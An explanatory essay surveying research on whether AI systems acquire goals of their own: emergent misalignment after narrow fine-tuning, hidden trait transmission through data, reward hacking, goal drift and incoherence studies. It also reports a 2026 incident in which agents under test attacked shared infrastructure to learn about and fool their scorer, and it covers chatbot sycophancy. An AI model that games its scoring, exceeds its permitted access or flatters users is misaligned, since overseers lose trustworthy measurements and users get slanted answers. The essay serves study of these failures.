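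Varying the training was less effective in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in the top right-hand corner, and it kept heading for the corner when they moved the cheese. When they varied the cheese's position during training, the agent still used location as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area. In another maze, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in its training ruled out that choice, so whether it was an error depends on what the researchers meant to reward.

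These agents acquired goals that nobody set, in the limited sense that they competently pursued the wrong thing. Varied training can often prevent this, though it wouldn't expose a goal that a system like Cotra's Alex was hiding.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Researchers have to infer what a language model pursues from what it writes and does. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. Every answer contained a security flaw, with no comment pointing it out. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected.

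GPT-4o fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave disturbing answers to harmless questions unrelated to programming. These included violent advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. With the same fine-tuning, the rate was about 50% for the later GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues, who first reported this in February 2025, call it *emergent misalignment*.

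Betley and colleagues trained other models to find the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. They therefore suspect that the model learns from the intention behind the answers as well as from the code.

Other training data can have the same effect. Betley and colleagues instructed a model to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers. Its answers often included numbers such as 666. A model trained on these sequences, without seeing the instructions, also became misaligned. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a stricter version. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, had it write number sequences, and discarded any that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations. Training a model on the remaining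 sequences could still make it misaligned, even though a developer might read all of them and find nothing wrong.

Few developers would choose to train a model on insecure code, but many train models to earn high scores, and models sometimes exploit loopholes in the scoring, which is called *reward hacking*. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic among those that found emergent misalignment, in this case after reinforcement learning with reward hacking. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Taylor and others in which reward hacking on harmless tasks also led to wider misbehaviour. If this holds for ordinary training, a loophole in a scoring rule might be enough to make a model misbehave in ways unrelated to it.

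But a model can misbehave without having a goal. Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as "diffuse, non-goal-directed", and contrast it with goal misgeneralisation. The CoinRun agent's mistakes all led to the same place, while the language model's harmful answers had no common purpose. The language model was more likely to deceive than the original model, but it still usually refused openly harmful requests, which would be strange if it aimed to do harm.

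### A new character or a spreading habit?

Some researchers attribute emergent misalignment to the model taking on an evil persona. If they are right, emergent misalignment would be closer to a learned goal, since a character can pursue the same aims in many situations. Li and colleagues argue instead that the model has learned something from its training data that spreads to similar questions.

Li and colleagues tested this using the numbers inside a model as it reads a question. These numbers place each question at a point in an abstract space, where questions the model treats as similar lie close together. Before any harmful training, they measured how far each of 822 test questions was from the centre of the harmful training data. They then trained the model on this data and had another model rate how evil its answers were.

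The closer a question was to the training data, the more evil the answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean that a more distant question always got a less evil answer. The original models showed almost no such pattern, with a correlation of −0.07. Li and colleagues found no such trend when they simply instructed a model to play an evil character.

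They also changed the format of the training data without changing its content, for instance by turning medical advice into computer code or code into advice. Changing the format cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. If a model had adopted the goal of harming people, the format in which it learned to do so should not matter so much.

This is good evidence against a complete change of character, but the correlation overstates how well anyone could predict a particular answer. Li and colleagues averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 questions and reported results from the part of each model where the pattern was strongest. The ratings are also rough, since they correlated with human ratings at only about 0.6.

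*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this account. It too found that misalignment varied from question to question, and that the model's internal activity before the narrow training helped predict where it would appear.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that the usual misalignment rate can change substantially for the same answers if researchers change the model that judges them or the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. The rate also doesn't distinguish a model that has become malicious from one that has become worse at everything. According to the paper, it is still an open question why the effects of narrow training spread so widely.

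Narrow training can give a language model harmful tendencies that nobody meant to teach it. The evidence that these tendencies amount to a goal is much weaker.

### Whether the misbehaviour lasts

An unwanted tendency would matter less if developers could easily remove it. Rao and colleagues tested this by repeatedly training one mid-sized model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on bad financial advice and then good, or the other way round, using 6,000 pairs of good and bad answers. At regular intervals they asked it eight harmless questions 50 times each and had another model judge the answers.

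In the first results, training on bad advice sharply increased misalignment, but training on just 40 examples of good advice brought it down again. The model then stayed well behaved even after further training on bad advice, as if the correction had made it resistant.

Rao and colleagues then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could make the corrected model misaligned again. The model had apparently been responding partly to the length of the answers.

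The researchers conclude that both misalignment and recovery depend heavily on superficial features of the data. This makes emergent misalignment look less like a deep-seated goal, but it also makes recovery less reliable. The experiments don't test goal-content integrity, which concerns whether a model would try to keep a goal if it could, because the researchers changed the model from outside and it had no opportunity to resist.

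### Preferences that fit together

*Utility Engineering* (2025) looks for goals in the choices language models make between outcomes in many scenarios. If a model never prefers A to B, B to C, and also C to A, a single utility function may be able to describe all its preferences.

"Utility Engineering" (Mazeika et al., 2025) reports that more capable models have more coherent preferences, which it describes as emergent value systems. It also suggests that correcting a model's outward behaviour may not be enough to control the model as it becomes more autonomous.

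They ask whether language models are "merely parroting opinions", and coherence alone can't rule this out. Human writing contains many stable opinions, for example that saving a life matters more than saving a sofa, so we would expect a model that reproduced these opinions more accurately to give more coherent answers. Safety training could have the same effect by teaching a model to give the same approved answer however someone phrases the question.

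A model can also choose between two described outcomes without working towards either. As Shah points out in discussing coherence arguments, an outside observer can describe a system as maximising something even when the system isn't pursuing anything. To connect the answers with goals, researchers would need to show that a model gives up something else it has been asked to do in order to bring about the outcome it says it prefers.

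### Drift over a long task

Goals might also change while an agent works. In their *Technical Report* on goal drift, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) instructed language-model agents to pursue a goal and observed how far the agents departed from it over more than 100,000 tokens (fragments of text), roughly the length of a novel.

The experiments tested two kinds of pressure. In one, something in the agent's surroundings encouraged a competing goal. In the other, the agent first had to pursue a different goal as a means to its original one, and the experiments tested whether it would later return to the original. For example, the laboratory assistant might spend weeks raising money for an experiment and then keep raising money after it has enough.

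All the agents tended to drift more when the task required them to adapt over a long period and when they were under adversarial pressure. This looks like the change Ngo and colleagues feared, in which a means becomes an end, but here it happened without further training.

Arike and colleagues found evidence for a more ordinary cause. As the record of an agent's work grew longer, the agent became more likely to continue the patterns in it. An assistant that has written fifty appeals for money may write another by continuing the pattern, without having reconsidered its purpose. If so, giving it an empty record and the original instructions should largely correct the behavior. Revised goals of the kind that Totschnig and Byrnes describe would be harder to remove, because the agent would have reasons for them.

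*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) builds on Arike's public code and argues that pressure from an agent's context can undermine its goals. It also cites Vending-Bench, a simulation in which models run a vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens. Even capable models sometimes failed catastrophically, but a model that stops restocking the machine may have adopted a new goal or may just be confused.

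### Wrong goal or hot mess?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to distinguish these possibilities. When an AI system does something wrong, it might be consistently pursuing the wrong goal, or it might be a "hot mess" whose mistakes serve no goal at all. They divided a model's errors into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct result, and variance is how much its results differ from each other. The model's *error-incoherence* is its variance divided by its total error.

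Suppose three assistants each make four estimates of how much a compound slows a bacterium's growth, and the correct answer is 50%. The figures are invented, and the example uses ordinary squared error for simplicity.

| Estimates (%) | Average | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 70, 70, 70 | 70 | 400 | 0 | 400 | 0% |
| 30, 70, 30, 70 | 50 | 0 | 400 | 400 | 100% |
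| 49, 53, 49, 53 | 51 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 80% |

The top two assistants are equally inaccurate, but only one of them makes the same mistake every time.

Hägele and colleagues applied this idea to models from Anthropic and OpenAI and to the open Qwen3 models. The tasks included programming problems and questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, and the researchers usually collected at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the greater the share of their errors that came from variance. When asked about being disconnected, Anthropic's Sonnet 4 answered differently almost every time, which we would not expect from a model with a settled desire to survive.

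Questions that take longer are often harder, so they also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts that were longer than usual were again more incoherent, although about as accurate as the shorter ones.

Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. This may help reconcile the study with *Utility Engineering*, because a choice between two outcomes is more like an easy question than a long project.

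In another experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. This is close to the kind of optimiser that Hubinger and colleagues discussed. As the models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They tentatively suggest that this is because almost none of the possible systems that produce text or actions would consistently optimise one thing. But this explanation resembles the unweighted counting argument that Belrose and Pope parodied, and developers are working hard to find systems that can complete long tasks.

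The forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* criticizes the measure itself. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has very high error-incoherence but makes hardly any errors. Similarly, the third assistant in the table has an error-incoherence of 80% but is by far the most reliable of the three. By the same measure, a rock is perfectly coherent. The post also objects that the study practically assumes models don't deceive their testers.

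*Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that the conclusion doesn't follow from the experiments, even if one accepts the measure. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the basic observation but argues that "incoherence" covers at least three kinds of failure, each with its own cause and remedy.

These criticisms limit what the study shows about goals. On nearly all its tasks, the right answer was known and a model had no evident reason to aim for a different one. Hägele and colleagues say they needed such tasks to measure bias, and that finding hidden goals remains important. They also believe the rewards in their tasks had no serious flaws. They worry that systematic error would come to dominate as models improve if the reward is flawed. Their results are therefore a reason to worry less about goals that arise by accident in well-designed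 training, but not a reason to worry less about goals that come from rewarding the wrong thing.

### What the agents at Hugging Face were after

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of OpenAI agents worked for days on related projects, though they were supposed to be taking a test separately. That makes the attack hard to describe as a mess. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) looked at why the agents joined in. The investigators had access to the agents' written reasoning and used AI to label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives per agent.

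| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to their task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever they might find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software that they were supposed to test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

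For about 60% of the agents, the main motive was to understand or get access to the program that would score them. For about 30%, it was to find solutions or other agents' records. METR says that these two motives were often hard to separate and that nobody had time to check the labels carefully.

Mistakes in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible to complete as intended. These agents tried to pass anyway. They assumed the scorer would check whether they had found the answer in the approved way, so they looked for a way to fool it. METR understands that OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

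Learning about the scorer was an *instrumental goal* for most of the agents, because they thought it would help them pass. Nobody had asked them to do it, so the goal was clearly their own in the weakest sense. However, METR found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and simply hoped to find something useful.

It is harder to explain why the agents tried to pass a test that they couldn't complete honestly. Their developers wanted to measure how well they could do a task, and an agent that shared this aim would have reported that the task was impossible. Trying to pass anyway suggests a learned goal of getting a high score, unless the agents understood their assignment as "pass this test".

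METR's investigation can't settle this because it did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. Cotra was one of the three investigators, so her earlier scenario may have influenced what they looked for, although the agents' own reasoning is full of references to the scorer. A better test would be to give the same agents tasks that nobody scores and tell them so. If they still looked for a scorer, this would suggest that training had taught them to care about scores in general.

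Some of the reasoning doesn't fit either explanation well. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for others. One of them reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to help strangers. These agents may have learned to cooperate in training, cared about the group's success, or played a role that other agents' messages suggested. Großmann's warning that a group might work towards something none of its members would pursue alone seems relevant, but METR's labels describe individual agents and can't show whether the group had a goal.

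### Agents with nothing to do

The Futurium member's claim is about an AGI that starts without any goal. The closest experiments leave an agent running without a task. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes a system in which a language model repeatedly acts, responds to its own output and stores information it selects for later use. The agents kept acting and fell into patterns that the paper calls "meta-cognitive" because they concerned the agents' own thinking. These patterns were consistent across runs, but different families of models behaved in measurably different ways.

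This is some evidence that a model without an assignment still has leanings, and the paper suggests that these could affect ordinary agents when they are idle or unsure what to do. It gives little support to the idea that reason leads every intelligence to the same goal, because the results depended on which company's model was used. The models' training is a more likely cause. The experiment's design also matters, since a program that repeatedly prompts a model to continue will get some output.

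*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) studies agents that choose their own tasks, though a user can give them prompts and feedback. The paper does not call this complete freedom, because an agent's design and opening instructions still limit its immediate goals, even if those instructions are as broad as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment". An agent that writes a poem and then a computer game under that instruction has chosen two instrumental goals, but someone else gave it the aim of being creative.

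### The evidence for each meaning

| "Its own goals" means | Best evidence for | Best evidence against | What these studies did not test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental goals on the way to a given goal | 97 of the 100 agents that METR examined wanted information about the scorer, mostly to help them pass | Many had no clear idea how the attack would help them | Whether the agents would have stopped if someone had cancelled the test or explained the scoring |
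| Learned goals that nobody intended | Agents trained by Langosco and colleagues skilfully went to the place where the coin used to be | A little variety in training largely fixed this, and Betley and colleagues call the misbehaviour of their language models "non-goal-directed" | Whether the agents at Hugging Face cared about scores for their own sake, and whether a capable model would defend a learned goal against correction |
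| Final goals that change through reasoning or drift | All the agents tested by Arike and colleagues drifted more on demanding long tasks | The drift came at least partly from repeating patterns in the agents' own records | Whether a model that reflects on its final goal would replace it and keep the new one |
| A goal reached by reason alone | Agents without a task settled into consistent patterns in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* | The patterns differed between families of models, which suggests that training shaped them | A capable reasoner with no instructions and no leanings from training |

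## How to check a claim that a whole field has missed a problem

Experiments can test what goals AI systems have, but they can't show whether researchers had already considered the possibility. That depends on what researchers have written, which a newcomer can check in six steps:

1. Restate the claim so that a document could refute it.
2. List the names that people in the field might use for the problem.
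3. Read the field's surveys, introductory texts and oldest papers.
4. Follow citations backwards and forwards from the most relevant works.
5. Ask specialists, and read what they recommend.
6. Decide whether the problem is absent, present under another name, present but disputed, or present but little worked on.

The Futurium post is a convenient test case because it is short and somebody has already answered it.

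### Restating the claim

The Futurium member claims that the field assumes an AGI will not come up with its own goals, and that everyone has overlooked the member's own observation. Evidence against the first claim may not count against the second.

Neither claim is easy to refute as it stands. "AGI alignment" could mean a few founding papers or every post on a forum, and "its own goals" has at least four meanings. A testable version has to specify the people, the meaning and the date. Cyras replied on 11 January 2024, so the post is no later than that, and the two claims become:

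- **Belief:** By January 2024, introductory texts on alignment said or assumed that an AGI would pursue only the goals people gave it.
- **Omission:** By January 2024, nobody writing about AI safety had discussed an AGI that doesn't know of any goal it should pursue and reasons its way to one from its own ignorance.

Several introductions to the field that say otherwise would refute the belief claim, while a single document that discusses the problem would refute the omission claim. It helps if the critic agrees to the wording of the claim before anyone starts searching. Otherwise, when someone finds a document, the critic can answer that it doesn't take the problem seriously enough, which is a different accusation and needs different evidence.

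### One name for two things, two names for one

A newcomer would probably search for a phrase like "AGI generates its own goals", which could miss relevant work. The title of the 2019 paper in which Hubinger and colleagues introduced inner alignment, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, contains neither "AGI" nor "goal". Richard Ngo asks directly what it means for an AI to have "a goal of its own" in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), but a search for the exact words "its own goals" could miss that too.

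Psychologists use the term *jingle fallacy* for assuming that two different things are the same because they share a name, and *jangle fallacy* for assuming that two things differ because their names do (Improbable Research, *Science fallacies in the Jingle Jangle Jungle*, 2020). The first makes people think they agree when they don't, and the second leads them to reinvent old ideas under new labels. Wikipedia traces the jingle fallacy to the psychologist Edward Thorndike in 1904 and the jangle fallacy to Truman Lee Kelley in 1927. Kelley had noticed that people treated "achievement" and "intelligence" as distinct although the evidence suggested a large overlap.

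In the Futurium exchange, the member and Cyras both use the phrase "come up with its own goals", possibly to mean different things, which would be a jingle fallacy. The member's impression that nobody has addressed the problem could be a jangle fallacy, if researchers discuss it in other words.

AI terminology makes such mistakes easy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that "alignment" can refer to one user's wishes or to society's values, and that "control" can refer to steering AI systems in general or to particular guardrails for AGI. *Rigor in AI* (2025) lists "value alignment" and "AGI" among terms with competing or even conflicting definitions.

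The remedy is to translate the claim before searching.

| The worry in ordinary words | Names to search for |
|---|---|
| It takes on extra goals in order to do what we asked | instrumental convergence, power-seeking, influence-seeking |
| Training gives it a goal that nobody wanted | inner alignment, goal misgeneralisation, mesa-optimisation, optimization daemons |
| It changes its mind about what it wants | goal-content integrity, goal drift, value drift |
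| It works out a goal by reasoning alone | orthogonality thesis, inevitablist theses, moral realism |

Someone outside the field wouldn't guess the term "optimization daemons", but each relevant paper contains a few more terms to search for, and the list is probably good enough when further papers stop adding to it. For the last row, the most useful search term is "orthogonality thesis", the name of the opposing view, because people who discuss whether reason could supply a goal mostly do so while defending or attacking that thesis.

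### Surveys, introductions and old papers

A survey shows what its authors considered the field's main problems at the time, so what it leaves out is also informative. For example, the 2018 survey by Everitt and colleagues does not include learned goals among its problem clusters, which is good evidence that they were not yet a standard topic.

An introduction to a field shows what newcomers are taught. Ngo's report opens by describing the key concern behind technical AGI safety research as the possibility of building autonomous agents, much more intelligent than people, "which pursue goals that conflict with our own". That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the field is founded on a belief that AGIs will be obedient. But the passage doesn't specify where the conflicting goals would come from, so it isn't evidence for or against the claim that the field has overlooked AGIs generating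 their own goals.

Old papers matter because researchers stop defending ideas that everyone around them accepts. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation" in 1968 (according to a reader's comment on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, 2011). For example, physicists no longer cite Newton when they use his laws. Someone who reads only recent alignment papers might find many techniques for correcting a model's goals but little explanation of why those goals might be wrong. Older papers, such as Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012), give that explanation.

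Citations then connect these works to others. A paper's references list earlier works, and a database such as Google Scholar lists later works that cite it. The references in the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues include earlier discussions of optimization daemons. Among the later works is a response by Ngo, who thinks the paper's definition of an optimiser is a promising start but asks what, if anything, a human brain "explicitly" represents. Searching later works is a good way to find objections raised after a paper was published.

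The most useful citation trail for checking the claim that alignment research has overlooked this problem runs from Armstrong's defence of the orthogonality thesis back to Kornai and Gewirth, who asked the same question as the member but expected a different answer.

### How much a reference list leaves out

Checking one or two reference lists is not enough. The best evidence for this comes from medicine. *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research* (2011), by Karen Robinson and Steven Goodman of Johns Hopkins University, examined how often reports of clinical trials cite earlier trials of the same treatment. It used 227 meta-analyses, studies that combine the results of several trials. If two trials appeared in the same meta-analysis, there was an obvious reason for the later one to cite the earlier one. Robinson and Goodman checked whether it did, ignoring pairs published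 within a year of each other.

In a sample of 1,523 trials from 1963 to 2004, the median report cited 21% of the relevant earlier trials. Of the 1,101 reports with at least five earlier trials to cite, 23% cited none and another 23% cited only one. The median number of citations was two, however many earlier trials there were. Two citations would be 40% of five earlier trials but only 10% of twenty. Reference lists therefore become less complete as more trials are done on a question.

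Robinson found several papers whose authors claimed to be first even though many trials had preceded theirs, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Johns Hopkins Study Finds Majority of Clinical Trials Ignore Relevant Research* (2011). She suggested that leaving out similar work can make a finding look more like a breakthrough, and that journals reward this.

Kent Anderson, the founder of The Scholarly Kitchen, had a less sinister explanation. Research reports follow a fixed form in which authors acknowledge a few predecessors and move on, and many journals limit the number of references. The authors may have described the earlier trials in detail when they applied for funding. Robinson and Goodman acknowledge that they couldn't find out why authors left trials out, and Anderson thought they should have asked them. A commenter on his post offered a third possibility, recalling a venerated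 scientist's advice to search the earlier literature but "not to search too hard".

The right explanation matters for judging the authors, but whichever it is, a newcomer who relies on reference lists can miss earlier work. Suppose that each relevant paper cites a fifth of the earlier work on its subject. The chance that one reference list omits a particular earlier paper is then 80%. If ten lists were independent, the chance that all ten omit it would be 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%. The true chance would be higher, because authors copy references from each other.

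Researchers have since become better at citing earlier work, but they still don't do it reliably. In *Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021*, Jia and colleagues (2023) examined 4,003 trials on subjects that already had a systematic review from Cochrane, an organisation that specialises in these studies of the existing evidence on a question. About 40% of the trial reports cited no earlier systematic review. Trials in journals that required authors to cite systematic reviews were no more likely to cite one.

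Authors also advertise novelty more than they used to. Vinkers, Tijdink and Otte (2015), in *Use of positive and negative words in scientific PubMed abstracts*, counted 25 positive words, including "novel", "unprecedented" and "groundbreaking", in the titles and abstracts of biomedical papers. The share of records containing at least one of these words rose from about 2.0% in 1974–80 to 17.5% in 2014. Neutral words showed no such increase, and the same positive words became only 46% more common in published books between 1975 and 2009.

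Later studies show similar growth. *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts* covers 901,717 abstracts of successful applications to the US National Institutes of Health. The share containing at least one of 139 promotional adjectives rose from 72% in 1985 to 97% in 2020, and "novel" increased the most in absolute terms. Halvorson, Wong and Feeley (2024) looked for the same adjectives in abstracts from orthopaedic surgery journals in *Increasing Use of Promotional Language in Orthopaedic Surgery Abstracts*, and found that the share rose from 67.0% to 92.5% over the same period.

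Vinkers and colleagues did not examine the context in which words like "novel" appeared, and a drug described as "novel" may really be new. They also couldn't rule out that research had improved. None of these studies covers AI safety or measures how often someone who accuses a whole field of missing a problem is right. They do show that professional researchers who want to publish often overlook or omit earlier work, so we should expect an outsider who posts on a forum to do so at least as often. The same caution applies to alignment researchers who say they were first.

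### The three texts that Cyras recommended

Asking a specialist is much quicker than searching, but the answer is only a guide to the evidence. Anyone can read the three texts Cyras recommended and check whether they show that the field expects an AGI to come up with its own goals.

The first is the chapter on goals and agency in *AGI safety from first principles*. Ngo distinguishes an agent's *design objectives*, which evolution or its developers selected it to do well at, from the goals that the agent itself wants to achieve. Insects, for instance, contribute to complex societies because evolution gave them the right instincts, without understanding what those instincts are for. He then lists six abilities that make a system goal-directed:

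- understanding that it is part of the world
- considering long and varied plans
- choosing between plans by their outcomes
- caring about effects that are large or far away
- working as a unified whole
- adapting its plans when circumstances change

This is a clear discussion of AI systems with goals of their own, published more than three years before the reply. But Ngo treats whether AGIs will have such goals as an open question. He thinks developers might build AGIs that follow instructions very well without having any goals, much as a calculator does arithmetic. In his view, the six abilities "won't arise without selection" for them in training. He also gives reasons to expect that selection, for example, that goal-directed systems would be more useful and so more profitable.

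His position therefore contradicts both the member and Cyras. If goal-directedness has to come from training rather than from reasoning ability alone, a very intelligent system could answer questions that no human can and still have no goals.

It is also unclear how far Ngo speaks for anyone else. He says he set out to summarise other people's arguments, but the report came to represent his own views more and anyone else's less. So the chapter shows that a researcher had discussed the question, but it is weaker evidence of the field's main premises.

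The second text is the LessWrong question about why alignment posts assume AGIs will have fixed goals. That complaint is close to the opposite of what Cyras cites the question for, so it partly supports the critic. But some replies say that an AI's goals would change before they settled, so the page as a whole shows a disagreement.

The third, *AGI doesn’t need understanding, intention, or consciousness in order to kill us*, is a popular article from early 2023. It says that an agent's final goals "may evolve over time" as it learns, which supports Cyras more directly than anything in the other two. It also claims that an agent unsure of its final goals will still see the value of instrumental goals such as energy, computing power and self-protection.

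That is almost the same as the member's observation. The article gives little argument for it and presents it as part of instrumental convergence rather than as a discovery. But the article was already online when Cyras replied, which casts serious doubt on the claim that everyone had overlooked the idea.

But the article carries little authority. Its author used ChatGPT to write large parts of it and wanted to persuade a general audience that AGI is dangerous. A commenter also objected that it blurs the difference between what evolution selected our genes for and what people want, a distinction central to the study of learned goals.

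Cyras was therefore right that the member had misdescribed the field, but the three texts don't establish the premise Cyras offered instead. In them, one researcher asks when AI systems would have their own goals, people on a forum argue about whether those goals would stay fixed, and a popular writer thinks they might not. A reader who trusted the reply without opening the links would still have had an oversimplified picture of alignment research.

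### "ChatGPT agrees with me"

The Futurium member also reports that ChatGPT agrees with the argument. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot might agree whether the argument was good or bad.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering and agreeable. Later that year, Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Their study covered personal conduct, not philosophical arguments, and the member used an older chatbot. Still, a tendency to side with the user would be a problem in either case.

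A chatbot's agreement that a field has missed a problem is weak evidence, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose that one in ten such accusations is sound, and that a chatbot agrees with 90% of the sound ones and 80% of the unsound ones when their authors present them. Out of 1,000 accusations, it will agree with 90 sound ones and 720 unsound ones, so its agreement raises the chance that an accusation is sound from 10% to only about 11%. If a more neutral question reduced its agreement to 80% of the sound accusations and 20% of the unsound ones, the chance would rise to about 31%.

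Asking a chatbot for criticism doesn't achieve much at the end of a conversation in which it has repeatedly given way. In *Alignment is not intelligent*, after Claude had conceded, the author asked it to look again for weak spots in the argument. Claude raised three, dismissed each of them itself, and then reported that it was struggling to find any real weaknesses.

The same author later put the puzzle about the cup maker to three chatbots. ChatGPT and Gemini answered that the agent would start the paperclip factory six hours before its goal changed, so that production would begin at midnight. Claude answered that the agent would start it at midnight. None of them gave the commenter's answer, that an agent that cares only about cups has no preference. The author took this as a sign that the commenter's view was questionable, but the chatbots were trained on much the same human writing, so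 their answers aren't independent evidence.

A better way to ask is to start a new conversation, attribute the argument to nobody in particular, and request facts that one can check. For example:

> A forum post argues that an AI with no goal would decide to seek power because it might be unaware of some threat. Which works published before 2024 discuss this argument or a similar one, and under what names? Which step would a critic reject, and why?

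One can test a chatbot's agreement by presenting the opposite conclusion just as sympathetically in a separate conversation. If the chatbot agrees with both conclusions, its agreement is not evidence for either. The works it lists may still be useful, but one has to look up each of them, because chatbots sometimes invent references or misdescribe real ones.

### Classing the result

After gathering the evidence, the newcomer can choose among four verdicts. The verdict on a problem can depend on what "its own goals" means.

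| Verdict | What justifies it | What fits in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Searches under all the likely names find nothing, and specialists can't name a text that addresses it | None of the four meanings |
| Present under another name | Texts describe the same problem in different words | Instrumental goals, as instrumental convergence; learned goals, as inner alignment and goal misgeneralisation |
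| Present but disputed | Texts consider the same step and disagree about it | A goal reached by reason alone; whether an AGI's final goal would stay fixed |
| Present but little worked on | Texts exist, but a count of papers, people or money shows that they are few | Possibly final goals that change through reflection |

"Absent" is the hardest verdict to justify, because one more search might always find something. "Little worked on" has to be supported with numbers, not an impression from a few weeks of reading. The belief claim fails on this evidence, since Ngo's introduction describes the opposite concern. The omission claim fails too, unless the member insists on a difference between having no goal and being uncertain what the goal is.

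### When specialists dismiss a good criticism

The procedure could also lead someone to dismiss a good criticism. Specialists hear many bad criticisms and may reject a good one because its author uses the wrong words, overstates the case or writes "I am sure it is correct". They may also mistake it for a similar idea they already know.

This happened in the discussion of *Alignment is not intelligent*. The first substantial reply, the one about competing intelligences, linked to a similar-sounding text. The author called this a typical reaction "after a superficial glance" and said, correctly, that the argument was about something else. The same commenter then carefully answered the actual argument, but eventually found the debate exhausting and left. The author, still worried that people would overlook the problem, asked to be put in touch with someone else and offered to pay.

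Specialists who leave a debate haven't refuted the criticism. A fair test is to rewrite the criticism in their own vocabulary, without the accusation, and ask again. The Futurium post might become, "Would an agent with no utility function, but with some chance of acquiring one, have a reason to keep its options open?" This removes objections that were only about tone or terminology. A good answer should identify the step that fails, or name a text that deals with that step and not just with the general topic.

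The newcomer should suspect a real gap if one specialist says the problem is obviously impossible while another says everyone already assumes it, or if the texts they recommend are about something else. Another sign is that the standard theory assumes that the problem doesn't arise, and nobody has shown that its conclusions hold without that assumption. This last sign is present with fixed final goals, since the prediction that an AGI would resist correction depends on assuming them.

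Sometimes researchers point out a gap themselves. Ngo divides AIs that seek power into those that want it as a means to something else and those that want it for its own sake. He wrote that most of the debate had been about the first kind and that the second "hasn't been explored in much depth", though he considered it important. The LessWrong author predicts an AGI of the second kind, which would gather power endlessly whatever its designers wanted.

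Two years later, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann described how training might turn the pursuit of resources from a means into an end, so researchers have at least begun to fill this gap. Their explanation relies on training rather than reasoning alone. A critic who asked in 2020 why so few people were studying AIs that want power for its own sake could have cited a researcher who agreed that the question was fair.
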